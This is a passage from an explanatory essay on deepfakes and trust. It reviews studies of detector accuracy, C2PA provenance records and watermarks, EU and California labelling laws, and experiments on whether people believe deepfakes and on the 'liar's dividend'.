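The detectors would probably do better on ordinary uploads than these figures suggest, because people tended to submit media they could not judge themselves. The audio result may be too high, because when the researchers could not trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. The labels therefore partly depended on the kind of product being tested. The best image detector almost never labelled a real picture fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

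Poor tuning also accounted for part of the open-source detectors' failure. Chandra and colleagues retrained one simple image detector on some of the new data and reached only 63% accuracy. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% with the same approach by choosing better training settings, nearly matching the best commercial product.

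Detectors also had trouble with political fakes. For *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 232 images and 173 videos, most of them fake, that had circulated on social media since 2018. No academic detector exceeded an AUC of 0.75. Reality Defender, a commercial product, judged 93.5% of the images correctly, but the three commercial tools that accepted video were right only 45% to 77% of the time. About 81% of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have been right more often than any of the three.

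An accuracy figure can mean little on its own. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, on which always answering "fake" scores 79%. Some detectors ranked the images well by how likely they were to be fake, but set the threshold for calling an image fake in the wrong place. The set had only 21 real images, however, so one extra false alarm raised a detector's error rate on real images by almost five percentage points.

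GPT-5, a general chatbot, had the best result on the political videos, with an AUC of 0.85. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots may benefit from being able to look things up online. If so, GPT-5 may have checked facts as well as pixels, which is closer to the mixed system Clark wanted than to a pure detector.

In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 fake images with recent tools and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.6. Ordinary compression or image enhancement could lower the scores significantly, so sharing a fake can make it even harder to detect.

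Constant retraining may help detectors keep up with new fakes. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a system from their company, BitMind, that pays outside developers to compete at making fakes and detecting them. New generators enter the contest within hours, and BitMind builds its detectors from the results. Its April 2026 version scored 0.915 on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and 0.822 on the videos, slightly above the best commercial scores from 2024, but it had the advantage of being tested on fakes that were by then about two years old.

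In a separate test on media from newer generators, successive versions of BitMind's detector raised the score on images from 0.842 to 0.902. This suggests that a developer can keep a detector current by paying for fresh examples, but not that the detector will work on generators absent from its training data. BitMind also published a weaker result: with the threshold set to flag 1% of real videos by mistake, the detector caught only 24% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024. At those rates, the 100,000 uploads in the earlier example would produce 24 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

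The answer to Clark's question is discouraging so far. Detectors can catch up with known generators, but nobody has shown that they can keep an advantage. Current tools are better at helping an investigator than at moderating a platform on their own.

### Records of where media came from

Clark's other approach was to identify genuine media. Under his "Verified Human" proposal, platforms would confirm which posts came unaltered from a phone. "Verified Image" was his name for a log of changes made in editing software. Platforms would label everything else "unknown" and might add a warning if their detectors flagged an item as fake. He said in a footnote that such a warning could help forgers test their work, and he deferred to security experts on how much to disclose.

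The industry has since built something close to "Verified Image". In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which publishes a technical standard for provenance records. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators can all use it, in roughly the following way:

1. The device or program writes down facts about the file, such as what made it, when, and which edits followed.
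2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key, and includes a certificate identifying the key's owner.
4. It attaches the signed record to the file. A compatible editing program later adds its own signed record, which refers back to the earlier one.
5. Software that checks the file verifies the signature, looks up the certificate on a list of trusted issuers, and recomputes the hash to see whether it still matches.

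A valid provenance record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real, because a camera will sign a photograph of a fake image displayed on a screen. The signing device can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6III camera after a user got the camera to sign an image it had not taken.

C2PA addresses one difficulty that Doermann raised in 2019. He disliked the word "authentication" because everything posted online has been changed in some way, if only by cropping or a colour adjustment, and adding a flower to a picture is very different from replacing a face. With C2PA's signed list of edits, viewers can tell these kinds of changes apart, which they couldn't do from a simple tick.

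Watermarks put the signal into the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image in ways that people cannot see but matching software can recognise. A watermark can survive some copying and compression that would strip an attached record, although a determined forger may be able to damage it. It usually carries less information than a record, often little more than which company's system made the image. Neither watermarks nor attached records help when a generator's maker declines to take part, and someone who runs a freely downloadable generator at home can often delete the step that adds the mark.

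Lin and colleagues warn that labelling some fakes may lead people to trust whatever has no label. Clark's "unknown" label avoids this problem in principle, because it marks a missing record as missing information. But it would appear on almost everything for years, including most genuine videos.

Platforms have weakened provenance records further by discarding them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Platforms routinely compress uploads and remove attached data, which saves space and can protect users who don't realise a photograph contains their location. One remedy is to add a watermark that software can use to find a stored copy of the record.

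WITNESS, a human rights organisation whose recommendations Clark said overlapped with his, raised an objection to provenance records in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019). People who film abuses may have old phones that cannot produce a verified record, or may not want one because its time and location could lead the police to them. If audiences come to expect verification, these witnesses will be among the first they disbelieve. The C2PA provenance standard does not require a photographer's name and lets users remove some details, which reduces the risk of exposure. Audiences may still disbelieve footage that has no record, however, and Clark's default label could make this more likely.

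### Labelling laws

Since August 2026, both the European Union and California have required AI companies to mark synthetic media. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Organisations must also clearly label any deepfakes they publish, and any AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The duties began on 2 August, but the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement.

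The Commission's code is voluntary and asks providers to use several layers of marking, which makes sense because platforms can easily strip an attached record. Companies that break the law itself risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The EU rules also cover text, which doesn't come from a camera and often has no file to sign. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text written by its Claude models.

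California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose AI image, video or audio services have more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August they have had to embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public tool for detecting AI-generated media, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and TechInformed reports that each day counts as a separate violation.

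The more important change may come on 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) says the amended law will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, show it to users and let them view or download it instead of removing it. That duty addresses the failure in the *Post*'s test. Duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028, which would bring California close to Clark's original scheme. A bill to rewrite the Act was pending in the state legislature when the first duties took effect, so the later ones may change.

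### What government measured

Clark wrote "we don't know!" in answer to how good the fakes and detectors were in 2019. Researchers had ways of scoring generated media but had not agreed on standard methods. He wanted government to bring academics and companies together to agree on some, and to build its own staff to track progress. At the hearing he added that academics should lead the work and outside scientists should be able to audit it, which might keep party politics from influencing judgements about what was fake.

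Congress soon acted on part of what Clark had proposed. In December 2019 it ordered an intelligence report on foreign use of deepfakes and authorised up to $5 million in prizes for detection research. A year later it passed the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, which directed the National Science Foundation to support research on synthetic media and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support work on measurements and standards. The NIST provision was close to what Clark had requested.

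NIST had already been running detection tests for DARPA's MediFor programme. In 2024 it began an evaluation called GenAI, in which some teams submit generators and others submit detectors to identify the generators' output. This is a direct way to study the race Clark described. NIST also published a review of labelling, watermarking and detection that year. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended turning another NIST deepfake evaluation into a formal guideline.

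DARPA followed MediFor with Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor, which looked for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings, as well as technical traces. In 2025, Lin and colleagues tested three SemaFor detectors on their political fakes, and one classified every fake video as real. The programme had ended by then and the detectors had been built for older kinds of fakes, so the result is weak evidence of how well they worked when new. It does show that a detector needs money for upkeep after the research grant ends, as Clark implied when he asked for a "consistent, long-term stream of funding".

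Independent tests also matter to anyone choosing a detector. Lin and colleagues found that several companies advertised accuracy above 98% or 99%, but four of the nine commercial image tools they tested scored below 65%.

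## Whether synthetic media has eroded trust

People still have to judge most recordings for themselves, because detectors and provenance records cannot yet settle most doubts. The witnesses in June 2019 feared that people would believe fakes, that they would stop believing genuine recordings, and that wrongdoers would exploit the doubt. The hearing did not clearly separate these fears, but each needs its own evidence. They also partly conflict, since a public that believes nothing is hard to fool with a deepfake.

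### The case for concern

Clark's main example of damaged trust was Gabon. President Ali Bongo had been ill abroad and out of public view for months when his government released a video of him giving a New Year's address. Some people suspected the video was a deepfake, and in January 2019 soldiers staged a failed coup. In a footnote, Clark cited the episode as "compelling evidence" that people who knew about deepfakes had become more suspicious of government videos at tense moments.

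His point does not depend on the video being fake, but one coup attempt is weak evidence for a general claim. People in Gabon had good reason to doubt their government's account of a sick president they had not seen, and an awkward video could have fed the rumours even if no one had heard of deepfakes.

Citron told the House Intelligence Committee that wrongdoers could benefit by dismissing genuine recordings as fake, an advantage she and Chesney had named the "liar's dividend". She said this was already happening at the highest level, citing President Trump's denial of the *Access Hollywood* tape of his own remarks about women. She also feared "trust decay", a gradual loss of faith in politicians, institutions and journalism, and thought newsrooms might withhold real evidence in case it was forged.

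Watts (2019) expected the damage to end in apathy. In *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, he told the committee that people who cannot tell fact from fiction will believe everything or nothing, and that those who believe nothing stop taking part in public life. He thought this had already happened in Russia, where the government puts out so many falsehoods that people give up. He also predicted that people would trust elections and social media platforms less.

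People have since dismissed genuine footage as fake, sometimes by honest mistake and without a politician who had something to hide. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, recount that police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of high-school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off the squad. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". In January 2021, some of Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although Trump had posted it himself.

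### How much doubt is reasonable

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a problem in probability. Suppose a voter sees a recording that has no provenance record and that a detector has not flagged. Let p be the share of all recordings that she believes are fake, and g the share of genuine recordings that carry a signed record, which a forger cannot copy. The detector catches a share s of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine recordings. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the recording is genuine:

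(1 − p)(1 − g)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − g)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)].

The liar's dividend here is the probability, in a voter's judgment, that a recording is fake even though a detector has not flagged it. With a detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, and with no recordings digitally signed, the dividend is about 2% if the voter thinks 10% of recordings are fake and about 8% if she thinks 30% are. It rises with her estimate even when the actual number of fakes stays the same, so anyone who exaggerates how common deepfakes are makes a liar's denial more believable.

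With provenance records, a politician gains nothing by denying a signed recording but can gain more by denying an unsigned one. If 90% of genuine recordings carry a signature and the voter again thinks 10% of all recordings are fake, the dividend on an unsigned recording rises to about 19%, because most genuine recordings are no longer in the unsigned group. This supports WITNESS's worry about people whose old phones cannot sign a video.

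The formula describes a voter who weighs evidence impartially and has no preference about the answer, but real voters often want a recording to be false.

### The case that society adapts

Jeffrey Westling, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank for free markets and limited government, sent the House Intelligence Committee a written statement for the same hearing. He argued that deepfakes were a familiar kind of problem. In 1990, the year Adobe released Photoshop, *Newsweek* warned that governments with something to hide would no longer have to worry about photographers. Westling thought this warning had proved wrong. People laughed at clumsy edits that left someone with an extra hand, and readers learned what software could do from scandals such as *Time*'s darkened cover photograph of O.J. Simpson. News organisations adopted codes of ethics, and the *Los Angeles Times* fired a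 war photographer who had merged two pictures into one.

Westling also doubted that realism makes a fake persuasive. He wrote that people judge a post by who shared it and whether it fits what they already think, and that a crude story can persuade them. In one experiment, almost 30% of subjects partly or fully "remembered" an event the researchers had made up. He also gave a counterexample to Clark's view that corrections spread less widely than the original. People liked or shared a doctored picture of a school-shooting survivor tearing up the US Constitution about 5,000 times before others exposed it, while one tweet debunking it drew more than 350,000 likes and shares. This is a single case involving a famous person whom many users were eager to defend.

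The history is encouraging, but in the 1990s editors controlled most of what the public saw, and they did much of the adapting. Westling conceded that debunking by journalists might become less effective as fewer people relied on traditional news. He also accepted that fakes would do harm while society adjusted, and wanted Congress to shorten that period by educating the public.

Some philosophers agree with him. *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023) describes Joshua Habgood-Coote's argument that talk of catastrophe assumes other people will believe anything that looks real. In practice, people rarely rely on their eyes alone, and they ask where evidence came from. Trusting photographs is also a fairly recent habit. In 1904 the critic Sadakichi Hartmann wrote that nearly every professional photographer used some form of trickery.

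Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes the idea that recordings have a special role in keeping testimony honest. He adds that a political deepfake has to appear at the right time and win the attention of a scattered online audience. Cheaper tools increase the supply of fakes, but not the time people have to watch them. Demand is also limited. False stories make up a small part of most people's news, and their keenest readers tend to be strong partisans, so the stories have less room to change their opinions.

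Many people are nonetheless worried about fakes. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on generative AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In a large survey of AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. These figures suggest that many people would put p, the share of recordings they assume to be fake, fairly high, though they don't show that fakes have persuaded anyone.

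### Whether people believe deepfakes

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, compared deepfakes with older forms of deception. In autumn 2020 they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans a mock Facebook news feed about candidates in the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). The differences could be due to chance. The deepfake did not damage opinions of Warren significantly more than an ordinary attack advertisement did.

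Clark and his fellow witnesses were right that many people would believe a deepfake. If they also thought video would be uniquely convincing, they were mistaken. That is only partly reassuring, because software now also writes false stories and clones voices.

The same people then tried to pick out the deepfakes from a feed of eight clips. 21% spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton made a mild point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Trump announced his resignation. More scandalous fakes attract more suspicion, which limits their use for creating scandals.

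Republicans and Democrats differed in how often they believed genuine clips. Half of Republicans, but only 20% of Democrats, believed real footage of Barack Obama apparently hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president. Among Republicans, 81% believed a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, compared with 58% of Democrats. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, which probably made them warier than they would be at home. Even so, the gap between the parties is hard to attribute to technology, because both groups watched the same clips.

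A British experiment examined uncertainty as well as belief. It used BuzzFeed's 2018 public service announcement, a deepfake in which Obama appears to insult Trump before the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is doing the voice. Researchers showed each of 2,005 people one of three versions and asked whether Obama had ever called Trump the name used in the video.

| Version | Believed it | Did not know |
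|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, no reveal | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

Cutting out the reveal did not make more people believe the insult, but it left more people unsure. Those who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. The researchers concluded that deepfakes can lower trust by creating uncertainty, and other writers often cite the experiment to support this claim.

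The effect on trust was very small, however. Seeing a version without the reveal raised the chance of a "don't know" answer by 8.5 percentage points, and uncertain people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale of trust. Multiplying the two gives a fall in trust of 0.015 points. The researchers assigned the videos at random but not the uncertainty, so something else about the uncertain viewers might explain their lower trust. No group watched an unrelated video, so the study could not show whether the deepfake lowered trust at all.

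PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were false. The researchers did the work in 2021 with voice actors and visibly flawed video, and the British and American experiments used fakes of a similar age. Today's generators produce far fewer visible flaws, so these older results may understate how many people a good fake would deceive.

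### Whether crying "fake" works

American political scientists tested the liar's dividend directly in five online experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. They showed 15,287 adults real, embarrassing remarks by one of four politicians who were no longer active. Most participants read the remarks, but some in two of the experiments watched them on video. The researchers then added an invented reply from the politician. In one version he claimed that the report was false and that nobody could tell what was true any more. In another he blamed his opponents for spreading what he called a falsehood.

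After a written report, both replies raised support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). In the first experiment, about 44% of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, while 32% to 34% opposed one who claimed the report was fake. Support rose among supporters of the politician's own party, independents and even supporters of the opposing party.

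The replies mostly failed when participants had seen a video. Only one of four tests found a gain (0.14 standard deviations), when the politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections. The tactic was therefore weakest against recordings, which had worried Citron and Chesney most. But the experiments ended before convincing video generators were widely available, and public awareness of deepfakes was growing quickly. The share of participants who had not heard of them fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% by November 2022. If people trust video because they think it is hard to fake, video's protection against the tactic may be shrinking.

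Part of the liar's dividend may be a benefit that politicians already gained from denying scandals before deepfakes existed. Support for a politician who claimed misinformation was 0.10 standard deviations higher than for one who apologized, but only 0.06 higher than for one who simply denied the scandal, and the second difference could be due to chance. However, plain denials might themselves work better now that people expect fakes.

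In the one experiment that tested fact-checking, it largely cancelled what politicians gained by falsely calling a report fake. The researchers also expected these false claims to reduce trust in the media, but they found no such effect when they compared the claims with silence from the politician. People trusted the media less after a false claim than after an apology, perhaps because a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists were right.

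### What to teach the public

Clark wanted the government to pay for AI education for children and adults, and cited *Elements of AI*, a free Finnish online course for people without technical training, as a model. He also suggested using large-scale education to make society accept that digital media is untrustworthy by default. These are different lessons, because someone can learn how a face-swapping program works without concluding that most videos are suspect.

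Ternovski and colleagues tested whether warning people about deepfakes makes them distrust video. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a genuine recording of the actor and half saw a deepfake of it. Above the clip, some also saw a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

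Among those who watched the deepfake, people who saw the warning agreed more strongly that the video was fake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, a small to medium effect. The share who called it a deepfake rose from 24% to 35%. But the warning also made people suspicious of the genuine recording, and they could not tell the two apart with or without the warning. In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched real footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Those who saw the warning were more likely to think the clip was fake, and the warning affected which policies they associated with Romney.

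This counts against Clark's default, because the warning made viewers more suspicious without making them better at spotting fakes. The experiments are weaker evidence against education in general, because the warning was two sentences long, sat directly above the video and gave no advice on how to check it. Clark also expected people to have trustworthy sources to consult, and these viewers had none.

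When Terri Sewell, a Democratic member, asked in 2019 what could be done about the liar's dividend, Citron said that educators should teach people about it so that they recognise when a wrongdoer is dismissing real evidence as fake. She wanted the public to be "skeptical without being nihilistic".

Doermann told the hearing that he had seen a surreal picture of the sky before a tornado in Maryland and assumed it came from somewhere in the Midwest years earlier. He ran a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, and found that it was real and taken very close to his home. His suspicion was useful because he checked it. Watts suggested adapting the unclassified courses in which US intelligence agencies teach recruits to evaluate sources. He was more worried about older people than about the young.

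Better teaching seems possible. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both helped people spot political deepfakes. The full BuzzFeed video, which explained the trick, left fewer viewers uncertain than the cut versions did, although it did not reduce the number who believed the insult. In another American experiment, news items that stressed the dangers of disinformation increased support for heavily restrictive regulation, while items that also explained the limits of disinformation made people less alarmed.

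Labels avoid part of the problem because they direct suspicion at a particular item. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, every label that researchers put on misleading AI-generated images reduced belief. Because all the images were misleading, the experiments do not show how a label would affect belief in an honest AI-generated image. More than two dozen US states now have laws on political deepfakes around elections, and most require only that campaigns disclose their use of AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Disclosure rules will inform viewers of official advertisements but won't do much about anonymous forgers, who have no reason to comply.

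### Elections and surveys of trust

The 2020 election passed without the kind of deepfake Adam Schiff had feared. Nieman Lab noted that convincing deepfakes were still hard to make and that liars had easier methods, such as putting a made-up quotation on someone's photo.

By 2024 the tools were much better, and people were using them. In January of that year, a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice encouraged 20,000 New Hampshire residents to skip the state's primary. Sorell's point about attention does not apply to a robocall, because the call goes straight to the voter's phone. But the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan analysed 78 political deepfakes and concluded that the threat of AI election misinformation had been exaggerated and that cheapfakes were far more common. Their collection includes only fakes that people recognised, and it does not measure how many votes those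 fakes changed.

Surveys of trust are even harder to interpret. In the experiments on the liar's dividend, among participants who had not seen a claim that something was fake, 28% said they trusted the media in February 2021 and 33% in April. In two surveys in November 2022, the figure was 23%. Awareness of deepfakes grew over the same period, but we can't tell from these figures whether that reduced trust.

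There are several reasons not to attribute the change in trust between the surveys to deepfakes. The researchers recruited one of the later samples through a different company, and both later surveys followed a bitter election campaign. Politicians were attacking the press throughout the period. Trust in news was already declining around the world by 2018, when deepfakes were about a year old and mostly pornographic. Distrust can also come first, since people who already distrust journalists will more readily accept that news footage is fake.

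To isolate the effect of synthetic media, researchers would need to compare similar people who had been exposed to different amounts of it over several years. That is difficult now that almost everyone has heard of deepfakes. The existing experiments assign exposure at random, so they can show cause, but they usually measure the effect of one clip or one denial within minutes. They could easily miss the slow decline in trust that Citron and Watts predicted.

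Surveys usually ask whether people trust "the media", which is also a poor measure of what Clark recommended. If someone stops believing anonymous clips and turns to a newspaper she knows, she has lost trust in digital media but gained trust in a source, so she might answer either way.
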